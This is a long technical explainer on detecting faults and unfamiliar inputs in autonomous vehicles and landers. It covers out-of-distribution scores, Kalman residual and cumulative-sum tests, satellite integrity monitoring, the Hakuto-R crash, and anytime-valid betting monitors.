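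The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax discards. Its basic form is the logarithm of the sum exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …. This logarithm is about 10 in the first case and about 2 in the second. A low score suggests that no class fits well. However, the usual training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly force the score to be low for unfamiliar objects. Engineers have to test whether it is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of recent methods, includes variants that modify the network's internal signals before calculating a score.

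The detector can also use distance as its score. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the detector measures how far these are from the features of the nearest training examples. This works if unfamiliar objects end up far from familiar ones. But if the network has learned only to separate bicycles from vehicles, its features may not capture the details that distinguish a pedestrian from a bicycle, and the two may end up close together.

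A detector can also use *reconstruction error*. A network learns to compress and rebuild images of familiar objects, and the detector raises an alarm if a rebuilt image differs too much from the original. The method misses unfamiliar objects that the network rebuilds well, which can happen if they are simple or made of familiar parts.

Changes in the classification over time can also be informative. Naveed and colleagues cite a survey of perception monitors, some of which look for inconsistencies while the system runs. Uber's software produced such an inconsistency 5.2 seconds before impact, when it changed the label from vehicle to other, but it treated the relabeled object as a new one.

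### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A vehicle may not need to classify an obstacle to brake for it in an emergency. *Class-agnostic obstacle detection* detects anything that occupies space on the road, for example by grouping laser reflections from points above the surface, and tracks its position and speed. This approach could have tracked the Tempe pedestrian, since the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

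An object's next movement is harder to predict if the model has no class for it. A pedestrian standing at the kerb and a signpost may have the same position and speed, but only the pedestrian might step into the road. If the vehicle allows for sudden movement by every object, it will drive very slowly past signposts. Spray and exhaust vapour can reflect laser light, so a vehicle whose detector ignores class may brake for them. An object that produces too few reflections will be missed whether or not the model has a class for it.

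*Vision-language models*, which learn from images paired with text, can describe objects outside the vehicle's list of classes. For example, one might describe a scene as a person pushing a bicycle when the classifier alternates between "vehicle" and "bicycle". Engineers could use such a model after a drive to search recordings for missing classes and behaviours. Using it for an emergency decision is harder because a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 20 metres during each second the model takes to respond. The model can also be wrong, particularly about objects unlike those in its training data, so its descriptions need testing too.

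### What a good score means on the road

Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's performance. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar object as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. The second, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar objects. For a vehicle, this is the rate of missed detections at a 5% false-alarm rate, even though the name refers to false positives.

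Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar objects are, which is convenient because researchers seldom know this. But the vehicle's designers have to consider it. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 95%, its scores for familiar and unfamiliar objects follow normal distributions of equal width, and one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar. The designers can then choose between thresholds such as these:

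| Familiar objects that cause an alarm | Unfamiliar objects detected | Alarms caused by unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 18% |

At the first threshold, which corresponds to an FPR95 of 25%, a vehicle that passes 100 familiar objects a minute gets five false alarms a minute. At the last threshold, it gets about one false alarm every ten minutes but misses more than three quarters of unfamiliar objects. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a detector is good enough to trigger the brakes. Requiring alarms in several frames would help if errors in different frames were independent, but an odd-looking bicycle may cause a false alarm in every frame.

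### When recognising the unknown is learnable

Better detectors might offer better trade-offs, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no detector can learn to do well in every situation from familiar objects alone. They define a situation by a distribution of familiar objects, a distribution of unfamiliar ones and the share of encountered objects that are unfamiliar. The task is *learnable* for a set of situations if, as its training data grow, a single algorithm approaches the lowest error its classifiers can achieve in each situation. It must also do so at a guaranteed rate that applies to the whole set.

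The difficulty is easiest to see if some familiar and unfamiliar objects look the same. Suppose 30% of bicycles and 50% of unfamiliar objects produce the same ambiguous reading, while all other readings are easy to tell apart. The error rate then depends on how the detector handles the ambiguous reading:

| Share of unfamiliar objects | Error if it accepts the reading as familiar | Error if it rejects it |
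|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 27% |
| 90% | 45% | 3% |

The detector should accept the reading in the first situation and reject it in the second. The training data contain only bicycles and are the same in both, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two situations, however many bicycles it is trained on. Fang and colleagues show that if every situation is possible, the task is not learnable for any set of classifiers that has more than one way to divide familiar from unfamiliar objects.

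The task can remain unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar objects never produce the same reading. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of classifiers that can reject any given reading, can accept infinitely many, and have a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexibly the classifiers can divide up the data. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification can be learned. It isn't enough here because a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the learner can't tell from the data whether a gap belongs to familiar objects that haven't appeared yet or to unfamiliar ones.

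The paper also identifies conditions under which the task is learnable:

- Familiar and unfamiliar objects never produce the same reading, the number of possible readings is finite, and the neural network is large enough. Digital cameras meet the condition on readings, but even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10 to the power 24,082 possible values, so this says little about how much data a vehicle needs.
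- There are finitely many possible distributions of familiar objects, and for each of them one classifier is close to the best on the familiar objects and on every possible kind of unfamiliar object. If the readings are also bounded, this is both necessary and sufficient for this set of situations, and the excess error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n for n training examples.
- Some classifier makes no errors at all, and familiar and unfamiliar objects together cover the whole range of readings without being extremely rare or concentrated anywhere. The set of classifiers must also be limited in its flexibility.
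- Unfamiliar objects always differ from familiar ones by at least some minimum distance. With suitable classifiers and a bounded range of readings, a detector based on nearest neighbours then succeeds in the long run.

The last condition helps in judging test results. Researchers often train a detector on images of handwritten digits and test it on photographs of textures or scenes, which look very different from digits. It is harder to tell apart two collections of small photographs with similar subjects, and Fang and colleagues warn that such tasks may not be learnable. A woman pushing a bicycle looks much like a cyclist, so a good result on digits and textures is weak evidence that a detector would recognise her as unfamiliar.

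Later work is somewhat less discouraging. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) adapts the theory to the measures researchers commonly use. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) drops the requirement of a common rate, so some situations may need far more data than others. Several of the impossible cases then become learnable, and the paper gives algorithms for them. Others remain impossible, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar objects never overlap.

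These theorems are about approaching the lowest possible error, which a vehicle may not need to do. If missing a pedestrian is much worse than slowing down unnecessarily, the vehicle's designers can reject the ambiguous reading in the example without knowing how common unfamiliar objects are. The vehicle will then slow down for every unfamiliar object that produces this reading, but also for 30% of bicycles.

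## Checking residuals and comparing sensors during operation

A vehicle's range filter predicts each reading before it arrives, so the vehicle can compare the prediction with the reading. But it has no list of everything that exists to check its object classes against. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks during operation whether an assumption still appears to hold. A *false alarm* occurs when the monitor raises an alarm while the assumption holds. A *missed detection* occurs when the assumption fails and the monitor raises an alarm too late or not at all.

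### The residual test

If the Kalman filter's model is correct, the residual r has a mean of zero and a variance of S = P⁻ + R. If the noise is also Gaussian, the normalised square r²/S follows a *chi-square distribution* with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. r²/S then averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a monitor can use 3.84 as its alarm threshold. For the obstacle filter with Q = 0.01 m² and R = 1 m², S is 1.105 m², and a residual larger than 2.06 metres in either direction triggers the alarm.

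The residuals of a correct filter are also uncorrelated, so the monitor can add up the last 30 normalised squared residuals. If the filter is correct, the sum averages 30 and exceeds 43.8 only 5% of the time. The sum may reveal a fault too small to notice in a single reading.

According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), a long-run average above 1 indicates that the reported variance is too small or the estimates contain a significant bias, and one below 1 indicates that the reported variance is too large. If Q and R are both 100 times too large, the average drops to 0.01, which reveals an error that tuning on the estimates alone would miss.

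However, the braking proof concerns the estimation error, which differs from the residual. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a related test that divides the squared estimation error by P. Engineers can run this test only in simulation or with an external reference system, because it requires the true state. A vehicle can run the residual test on the road because that test requires only the readings.

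The two tests can give opposite results. Once the filter has absorbed the constant 2-metre sensor bias from the earlier example, the normalised squared residual averages 1, as it should, but the normalised squared estimation error averages 43.

### A bias that fades from the residuals

Leaving noise aside, the first biased reading gives a normalised square of 2² / 1.105 = 3.62, just under the threshold. With noise, the test raises an alarm on that reading about half the time. The chance then falls quickly as the filter absorbs the bias:

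| Reading since the bias began | Average residual (m) | Average error after the update (m) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 48% |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.11 | 1.90 | 5% |

The alarm is most likely to go off while the estimate is still good. By the thirtieth reading, a faulty sensor is no more likely to trigger it than a healthy one.

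The sum is better at detecting the bias when it first appears. Over the first 30 biased readings, the sum averages about 50, above the threshold of 43.8, and triggers an alarm about 68% of the time. If no alarm occurs then, this test has no further chance to detect the bias, because over the next 30 readings the sum is again indistinguishable from a healthy sensor's.

A slowly growing bias has no clear onset. If it grows by 0.05 metres per reading, the filter follows it with a constant lag, so the average residual levels off at 0.53 metres, half its predicted standard deviation. The 30-reading sum then averages 37.5 and exceeds its threshold in about one window in four. After 100 readings, the estimate is about 4.5 metres too long.

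All these figures assume a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is too high for any vehicle. At ten readings a second, the single-reading test would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. To reduce that to one a day, engineers would have to raise the limit on the residual from 2.06 to 5.1 metres. The test would then detect a 2-metre bias on the first affected reading in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 cases.

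### Why a better algorithm can't find a constant bias

Suppose the sensor reports z = x + b + v, where b is a constant bias. As the comparison of robust filters showed, no calculation from these readings alone can distinguish the bias from a shift in x.

Control engineers describe this in terms of *observability*, meaning whether the readings determine the state. In Gustafsson and Hendeby's notation, the engineer stacks the matrices H, HF, HF² and so on, where F describes how the state changes and H how the sensor responds to it. If the rank of the stack equals the number of state variables, the readings determine the state. With the two variables x and b, H is the row (1 1). Neither variable changes systematically, so F is the identity matrix and every row of the stack is (1 1). The rank is therefore 1, and the readings determine only the sum x + b.

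NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends including sensor biases among the estimated states, which makes the filter's reported uncertainty more realistic. Suppose that before the first reading the distance has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the bias has one of 2 metres. A filter with a bias state soon estimates their sum accurately, but its reported standard deviation for the distance stays near 2 metres however many readings arrive. The distance estimate may still be wrong by 2 metres, but the filter no longer reports the standard deviation of 0.31 metres that it would without a bias state.

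NASA prefers *Gauss–Markov* models, in which the bias tends to decay towards zero while random changes renew it. A constant-bias model can become stale, and a random walk can overflow during long periods without readings. If the bias decays by a factor a at each step, the second row of the stack becomes (1 a) and the rank rises to 2. This makes the state observable, but only because the model assumes that the bias decays and the distance doesn't. If the real bias is constant, the filter eventually assigns all of it to the distance, and the estimate is again 2 metres too long.

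A bias that starts suddenly is easier to detect for a similar reason. The model treats a 2-metre jump in distance as very unlikely, so the jump raises an alarm. An obstacle that really jumped by 2 metres would raise the same alarm.

### Adding up small, persistent shifts

The chi-square test squares each residual and so discards its sign. A healthy sensor produces positive and negative residuals in equal numbers, whereas a growing bias makes most of them positive. A *cumulative-sum test* uses this information. Let y be the residual divided by its predicted standard deviation. After each reading, the monitor updates

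C (now) = max(0, C (previous) + y − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum does the same for negative residuals. Subtracting k makes C drift back to zero while the sensor is healthy.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the engineers want to detect. Among tests with the same average time between false alarms, a test with this setting detects a shift of that size soonest on average. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, combines this with h = 5, which gives one false alarm per 465 readings on average. The software company SigmaXL calculates that the test then takes 10.4 readings on average to detect the shift.

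These settings usually catch the 2-metre bias within about five readings. But if noise hides the bias for the first 14 or so readings, the average of y has fallen below 0.5 by then and the sum starts to shrink again.

For the growing bias, y settles at 0.5, so k should be 0.25, and h has to rise to about 8.4 to keep the same false-alarm rate. By a standard approximation, the alarm then comes after 40 to 50 readings on average, when the estimate is between 1.5 and 2 metres too long. That is far better than the windowed sum, but one false alarm per 465 readings still means one every 47 seconds. If the engineers allow only one a day, the average delay grows to roughly 100 readings, and by then the error is about 4.5 metres. (Other tests limit the chance of any false alarm over an unlimited run.)

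Navigation engineers face the same trade-off when they combine satellite signals with inertial sensors. *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems*, a thesis from Imperial College London, addresses it by testing how fast a standard test statistic grows instead of how large it is. This reduced detection time by 40% for the worst slowly growing error.

A more sensitive test also reacts to harmless imperfections in the model. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) shows residuals whose average is not zero because of a half-second delay and an imperfect model. A cumulative sum adds up this offset as it would any other. An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. Gustafsson and Hendeby recommend redesigning the filter if large residuals come from model errors or from wrong sensor offsets or variances, but restarting it if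 they come from outliers or numerical problems.

### Comparing two sensors

A second sensor measuring the same distance provides information that a single one lacks, because the difference between their readings depends only on their errors. The filter can't absorb a bias in this difference, so evidence of the bias persists.

Suppose two sensors have independent Gaussian noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the vehicle uses the average of their readings. The standard deviation is 0.71 metres for the average and 1.41 metres for the difference between the readings. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the monitor must allow differences of up to 4.42 standard deviations, or 6.25 metres. If one sensor develops a bias, the bias must exceed this threshold by 3.09 standard deviations, or 4.37 metres, for the monitor to miss it no more than once in 1,000 readings. The monitor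 therefore reliably detects only biases above about 10.6 metres. A bias just below that shifts the average by 5.3 metres, more than seven times the average's nominal standard deviation.

The engineers can lower these figures by averaging the difference over time. If the noise is independent between readings, averaging 100 of them reduces the average's standard deviation to 0.14 metres, and the test reliably detects biases above 1.06 metres. Collecting 100 readings takes ten seconds at ten readings a second, so averaging is better for detecting a shifted mounting than a sudden failure.

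### Protection levels

Engineers have developed this method furthest for satellite navigation, because aircraft rely on satellite positioning to land. Pullen and Joerger, in *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, define *integrity* as the level of trust users can place in a navigation system's output. Accuracy figures give the size of error that 50% to 95% of cases stay within. Where larger errors could kill people, engineers need bounds that errors have only a very low probability of exceeding.

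*Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, or RAIM, derives such bounds by comparing redundant satellite signals inside the receiver. Joerger and Pervan (2016) explain in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* that a receiver needs four satellites of one system to calculate its position, five to detect that one is faulty and six to exclude the faulty one. For a single distance, one sensor is enough to measure it, two to detect a fault and three to exclude the faulty sensor.

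A *protection level* is a probabilistic bound on the error of an estimate. The two range sensors show how engineers can calculate one without knowing the size of the fault:

1. Suppose sensor A is faulty and sensor B is healthy.
2. If there is no alarm, the readings differ by at most 6.25 metres, so their average is within 3.12 metres of B's reading.
3. B's reading is within 3.29 metres of the true distance except once in 1,000 readings.
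4. The average can therefore be wrong by more than 3.12 + 3.29 = 6.4 metres without an alarm at most once in 1,000 readings, whatever A reports.

The same argument works if B is the faulty sensor. The protection level is therefore 6.4 metres, far above the 2 metres in the braking proof. The protection level is proportional to the sensors' noise, so each sensor would need a standard deviation of at most 0.31 metres to bring the level down to 2 metres with single readings.

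Joerger and Pervan find the overall risk by multiplying the probability of each fault by the probability of a dangerous, undetected error under that fault, then adding the results. If each range sensor is faulty one time in 10,000, the risk is at most 2 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 2 in 10 million. The case without a fault adds practically nothing.

With three or more sensors, engineers can measure disagreement in several ways. One RAIM method runs a chi-square test on the differences between the readings and their common estimate. Another, *solution separation*, compares the estimate from all satellites with estimates that leave some out, much as the steps above compare the average with B alone. Blanch et al. (2012) use solution separation and explain why adding a chi-square test is prudent. Examples by Joerger, Stevanovic and colleagues suggest that the detection rule with the lowest integrity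 risk lies between the two methods.

Adding sensors makes errors easier to detect, but it also makes a fault in one of them more likely. For example, a receiver in Chicago that uses four satellite systems can receive 25 to 35 satellites. If it stopped at every fault, it would interrupt more landings than a receiver that uses fewer satellites. Excluding the faulty satellite lets the landing continue, but Joerger and Pervan show that this increases the integrity risk, because the receiver may exclude the wrong one.

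### Faults that sensors share

If both range sensors read 2 metres too long, the difference between their readings is still only noise. A monitor that compares them detects no fault, even though their average is also 2 metres too long. Adding more sensors with the same bias would not reveal the error.

The mathematics of RAIM generalizes this. The receiver computes a *parity vector*, which contains all the information in the readings about how they disagree. To do so, it multiplies the readings by a matrix that cancels any pattern a change in the true state could produce, so a fault with such a pattern also cancels and goes undetected. For sensors that all measure one distance, that pattern is an equal bias in each.

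This also limits voting among three sensors. If two share a bias, they agree with each other, and a majority rule excludes the only correct one.

As with the radar and laser sensor in fog, shared faults can account for most of the risk even when they are rare. If both range sensors share a dangerous bias one time in a million, this adds five times as much risk as all single faults combined. RAIM's risk budget includes a reserve for rare faults that the receiver doesn't monitor, but the size of that reserve has to be based on other evidence. Engineers can make shared faults less likely by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles and have separate mountings, clocks and power supplies, but comparing the sensors can't show that they have succeeded.

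### The loss of Hakuto-R

Two sources may also disagree when both work correctly, if the model that relates them is wrong. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in this way on 26 April 2023. The lander calculated its altitude from an inertial measurement unit and compared it with the distance to the ground measured by a laser rangefinder.

ispace (2023) reconstructed the descent from flight data. The lander began its descent at an altitude of about 100 kilometres. On the way to the landing site it crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high, the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude rose sharply as the ground dropped away. The discrepancy between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the designers had expected. The software classified the reading as a sensor fault and rejected the rangefinder's altitude data from then on.

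The lander completed its planned deceleration and slowed to less than 1 m/s. Its estimated altitude was zero, but the lander was about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. SpaceNews reports that it hit the ground at more than 100 m/s.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the rejection rule was meant to make the lander more robust against a failure of the sensor hardware. The rule was also more reasonable for the original landing site, a plain with few craters. The company changed the site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route.

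The change of site made the terrain, rather than a sensor fault, the more likely cause of a sudden jump in altitude. Suppose, for illustration, that the rangefinder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false jump of 3 kilometres during a descent. If the chance of an unexpected cliff on the plain is 1 in 100,000, a jump is 100 times more likely to come from the sensor. On a route across a crater rim, a real jump is almost certain, so the terrain is about 1,000 times more likely than the sensor to be the cause. A threshold that correctly treats the jump as a sensor fault on the plain would therefore be wrong on the crater route.

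The readings after the jump also could not have shown whether the sensor was faulty. A healthy sensor above lower ground and a faulty sensor with a constant 3-kilometre bias would both have reported a steady descent with the same offset. The bias is again unidentifiable without other information, such as a terrain map or a second altimeter.

### Rejecting the reading or doubting the model

When a residual is too large, the software can reject the reading and keep its estimate, or it can treat the estimate as unreliable and give the reading more weight. Rejection works well against isolated errors such as a stray echo. But if the environment has changed, the software can reject one correct reading after another, as in the atmosphere experiment described earlier.

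In the obstacle filter, this can last for more than ten minutes, even allowing for noise. Suppose the filter rejects every reading whose normalised squared residual exceeds 3.84, and another car cuts in 20 metres closer than the one the vehicle was following. The filter rejects the correct readings of the new car. Each rejection increases P⁻ by only 0.01 m², but S would have to reach about 104 m² before a 20-metre residual passed the test.

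A late reading can cause the same problem. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that during fast motion, an unmodelled delay can lead a filter to reject an otherwise accurate measurement. But repeatedly accepting late readings can build up errors in the estimate and may make the filter diverge.

NASA's *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) recommends a setting with three positions for each type of measurement: apply the residual test, reject every reading, or use every reading regardless of the test. The third position lets an operator overrule a mistaken rejection if someone notices it in time. If a filter has started to reject readings because its reported variance is too small, but its estimate still seems sound, the handbook advises that engineers may do better to reset the variance and keep the estimate than to restart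 the filter completely.

In the cut-in example, resetting P⁻ to 100 m² would raise the gain to 0.99, and the next reading would correct nearly all of the error. But if the sensor had failed instead, the same reset would replace a good estimate with a false reading. Resetting the variance after several consistent readings are rejected works only if sensor faults don't produce consistent readings, but a bias does.

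Hakuto-R's designers were right to worry about hardware. ispace lost its second lander, Resilience, on 6 June 2025, and this time the rangefinder was at fault. ispace (2025) found that valid measurements arrived too late for the lander to slow down enough. The company ruled out the landing software as the cause and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Trusting the sensor more, which is the obvious lesson of the first crash, would not have prevented the second.

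Rejecting measurements also distorts the evidence that engineers later use to judge the filter. Even if every assumption of the filter holds, the residuals that pass the test are smaller on average than the full set, because the large ones are missing. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of this effect. With a single sensor and a threshold of 3.84, the normalised squares of the accepted residuals average 0.76 instead of 1. If several echoes pass the test and the filter uses the one closest to its prediction, the average is even lower.

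An engineer who sees an average of 0.76 may conclude that the filter overstates its uncertainty and reduce the predicted variance by 24%. The test then rejects about 9% of good readings instead of 5%. Repeating the adjustment on each new set of accepted readings eventually raises the share to about 18%, if the true spread of the residuals stays the same. To correct for this, Or divides the normalised squares of the accepted readings by the expected factor, here 0.76, before comparing their average with 1. In his tracking simulation, tuning with this correction kept the estimated sensor noise close to its true level, while tuning without it did not. The factor is calculated for Gaussian noise and a correct model.

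## Testing a probabilistic model while the system runs

In a vehicle that takes ten readings a second, a residual test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, even if the model is true. A stricter fixed threshold makes false alarms rarer, but one will still occur eventually if the vehicle keeps driving. Engineers could instead tighten the threshold over time, for instance by setting the false-alarm chance at the nth reading to 0.05 / (n (n + 1)), since these chances add up to 5% over an unlimited run. But after an hour, the test would flag only residuals beyond 6.6 standard deviations, and it would still check each reading separately.

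A better approach is to accumulate evidence across readings, as the cumulative-sum test does. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that do this for models that predict probabilities. Such a monitor is *anytime-valid* if its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen number α, however long the run.

### Betting against the model

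The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each observation, it assigns a payoff to every possible outcome. It then multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the outcome that occurs. The payoffs must form a *fair bet*, meaning their expected value is at most 1 if the model is true. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 if α is 5%.

The guarantee comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939, now called Ville's inequality: if every bet is fair, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

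1. Suppose the model is true, and the monitor stops betting and keeps its wealth once it reaches 1/α.
2. Whatever has happened so far, the next bet multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average. The expected wealth after any number of observations t is therefore at most 1.
3. The wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/α in every run with an alarm by time t. The expected wealth is therefore at least 1/α times the chance of an alarm by time t.
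4. Together, these two facts limit the chance of an alarm by time t to α. The limit is the same for every t, so it also applies to the chance of an alarm at any time.

The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, and each bet may depend on everything the monitor has observed so far. Engineers can therefore check the wealth after every reading without increasing the false-alarm rate.

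A model learned from a finite amount of data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm against one exact model would give engineers little information. Kurečka and colleagues instead test a *robust model*, which gives a set of possible probability distributions for the next observation. A bet must be fair under every distribution in the set. They prove that betting is as good as any other method if finitely many linear limits define each set, such as a lower and an upper bound on each probability. In that case, for every anytime-valid monitor, some betting monitor raises its alarm at least as early in every run that the model allows.

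### A walk in the wind

In the running example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. It reaches the intended cell with some probability and otherwise slips one cell the other way. The model allows success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so rightward moves succeed with probability 0.95 and leftward moves with probability 0.55.

Suppose the agent always moves right, and the monitor's bet pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. The expected payoff is highest at the top of the model's range, where it is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. Because the monitor multiplies its winnings, what matters for detection is the average logarithm of the payoff:

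0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

At this average growth rate, the wealth reaches 20 after ln 20 / 0.045 ≈ 67 moves. Individual runs vary a lot. A run without a slip takes 32 moves, but each slip cancels the gains from nearly ten successes.

For each outcome, the best fixed bet pays the true probability divided by the closest probability the model allows, which is 0.95 / 0.85 for a success and 0.05 / 0.15 for a slip. This bet shortens the time to about 59 moves. Its growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which also determined which wrong class the pedestrian classifier would settle on.

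A larger bet can be worse. If the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 / 0.85 after a success and by zero after a slip, the expected factor per move in the wind is 1.12, but the first slip reduces the wealth to zero for good. The monitor raises an alarm only if the first 19 moves all succeed, which happens 38% of the time.

Making the guarantee stricter adds relatively few moves before an alarm. If engineers lower α from 5% to one in a million, the wealth required for an alarm becomes 50,000 times larger, but with the best fixed bet, reaching it takes about 272 moves instead of 59.

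### Choosing what to bet on

A real monitor doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to learn good bets during the run. Kurečka and colleagues divide its design into four choices:

- the *features*, or what the monitor uses from the history of observations;
- the family of betting rules it can choose from;
- the calculation that turns a rule into a fair bet;
- the method for learning which rule works best.

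Only the calculation of a fair bet affects the false-alarm guarantee. The other choices affect how quickly the monitor detects a false model, and the differences can be large. The following average detection times are for a line of 13 cells, an agent that chooses left 90% of the time, and α = 5%:

| Monitor | Information it uses | Steps with the best fixed setting | Steps while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
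| Reference | The true probabilities | 130 | Not applicable |
| Coordinate-based | The model's predictions and the agent's position | 175 | 350 |
| Score-based | How probable the model considered each outcome | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | A separate estimate for each cell and direction | Not given | 2,100 |

The transition-wise monitor is slow because it has to learn the same wind separately in every cell. The score-based monitor learns quickly but uses too little information, and in one case it can't detect the wind at all. Suppose the agent chooses left and right equally often, and slips on 5% of its moves to the right and 45% of its moves to the left. It then slips on 25% of all moves, which is exactly the middle of the model's range. Because the score-based monitor doesn't distinguish the directions, the two errors cancel and its wealth doesn't grow, however long it runs.

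A range monitor could have the same weakness if it only counted how often readings fall inside their predicted 95% intervals. If half of the driving is on wet roads, where 90% of readings fall inside, and half is on dry roads, where 100% do, the total is still 95%.

The monitor can construct a fair bet by estimating the real distribution, finding the closest one in the model's set, and paying the ratio of the two probabilities, as in the 59-move bet. If its estimate lies inside the set, every payoff is 1, so the monitor risks nothing while the data fit the model. A simpler method is to choose any payoffs and scale them down until they are fair. For the score-based monitors in the experiments, the ratio method raised the alarm earlier than the scaling method in 77% of runs and later in 5%.

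Kurečka and colleagues also propose a monitor that bets with 300 randomly chosen settings at once and uses their average wealth. An average of fair bets is fair, so Ville's inequality still applies. The average is at least 1/300 of the best setting's wealth, so if that wealth grows as fast as the 59-move bet's, averaging delays the alarm by at most about 112 moves.

They compared these designs in 925 cases over 23 simulated environments. Eighteen of the environments were standard Markov chains (random processes whose next state depends only on the present one), such as models of communication protocols, and five were grids or lines with wind. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with α set at 5%. In the 148 cases where the model was true, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

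Detection was less reliable. Even a reference monitor given the true probabilities raised no alarm in about a tenth of the runs with a false model. Of the 210,221 runs in which it did raise one, the averaging monitor missed 5.0%, the score-based monitor 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. In the wind environments, adding the agent's coordinates to the features nearly doubled the number of runs in which the averaging monitor detected the false model. Coordinates help there because the wind pushes the same way everywhere. Engineers who don't know what kind of fault to expect may not choose the features that would reveal it.

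### Faults that begin later

In these experiments, the model was wrong from the first step. A fault that begins later can be much harder for a betting monitor to detect, because the monitor may have lost most of its wealth by then.

For the range sensor whose bias grows by 0.05 metres per reading, the residual divided by its predicted standard deviation, y, levels off at an average of 0.5. A payoff of exp(0.5y − 0.125) has an expected value of 1 if the filter's model is true, and is suited to detecting a shift of this size. If the bias starts to grow when the monitor starts, the wealth, growing at its average rate, reaches 20 after about 43 readings, when the distance estimate is about 1.7 metres too long.

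But while the sensor is healthy, the average logarithm of the payoff is −0.125, so the wealth shrinks as quickly as it later grows under the fault. After one healthy minute, it takes a minute of the fault for the wealth to return to its starting value. By the time the monitor raises an alarm, the estimate is more than 30 metres too long.

Kurečka and colleagues point out that engineers can turn any betting monitor into an *e-detector*, which looks for a change at an unknown time. One version effectively starts a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every reading and adds up the wealth of all the bets so far:

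D (now) = payoff × (D (previous) + 1)

A recent bet hasn't lost much before the fault begins, so the total can grow quickly. This detector limits the average rate of false alarms, but not the chance of ever having one. At ten readings a second, a threshold of 864,000 makes the average time to a false alarm at least a day. The detector then takes somewhat more than 100 readings to detect the growing bias, about as long as the cumulative-sum test with the same false-alarm rate.

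### ModelPlex: monitors derived from a safety proof

A single slip can't disprove a model that gives slips a 25% chance, but if a model sets hard limits on what can happen, one observation outside them can disprove it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses this to connect a safety proof to the machine it is about. The method applies to *hybrid systems*, which combine discrete control decisions with continuous physical change.

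The example is a water tank that must never overflow. Let x be the amount of water, m the maximum, and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The controller may choose any inflow f between −1 litre per second (draining) and (m − x) / ε. Even the largest permitted inflow adds at most m − x before the next decision, so the tank can't overflow in the model. A theorem prover can verify this for every possible run.

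ModelPlex then derives a runtime monitor from the same model and proves that the monitor is correct. Suppose a tank holds at most 10 litres and contains 9.5 litres now, and the controller makes a decision at least once per second. If the controller requests an inflow of 0.8 litres per second, the monitor rejects it because any inflow above 0.5 could overfill the tank before the next decision. If the controller requests 0.2 and the sensor shows 9.9 litres a second later, the physical part of the model has failed, because it predicts 9.7. In both cases, the monitor triggers a fallback action, such as closing the inlet.

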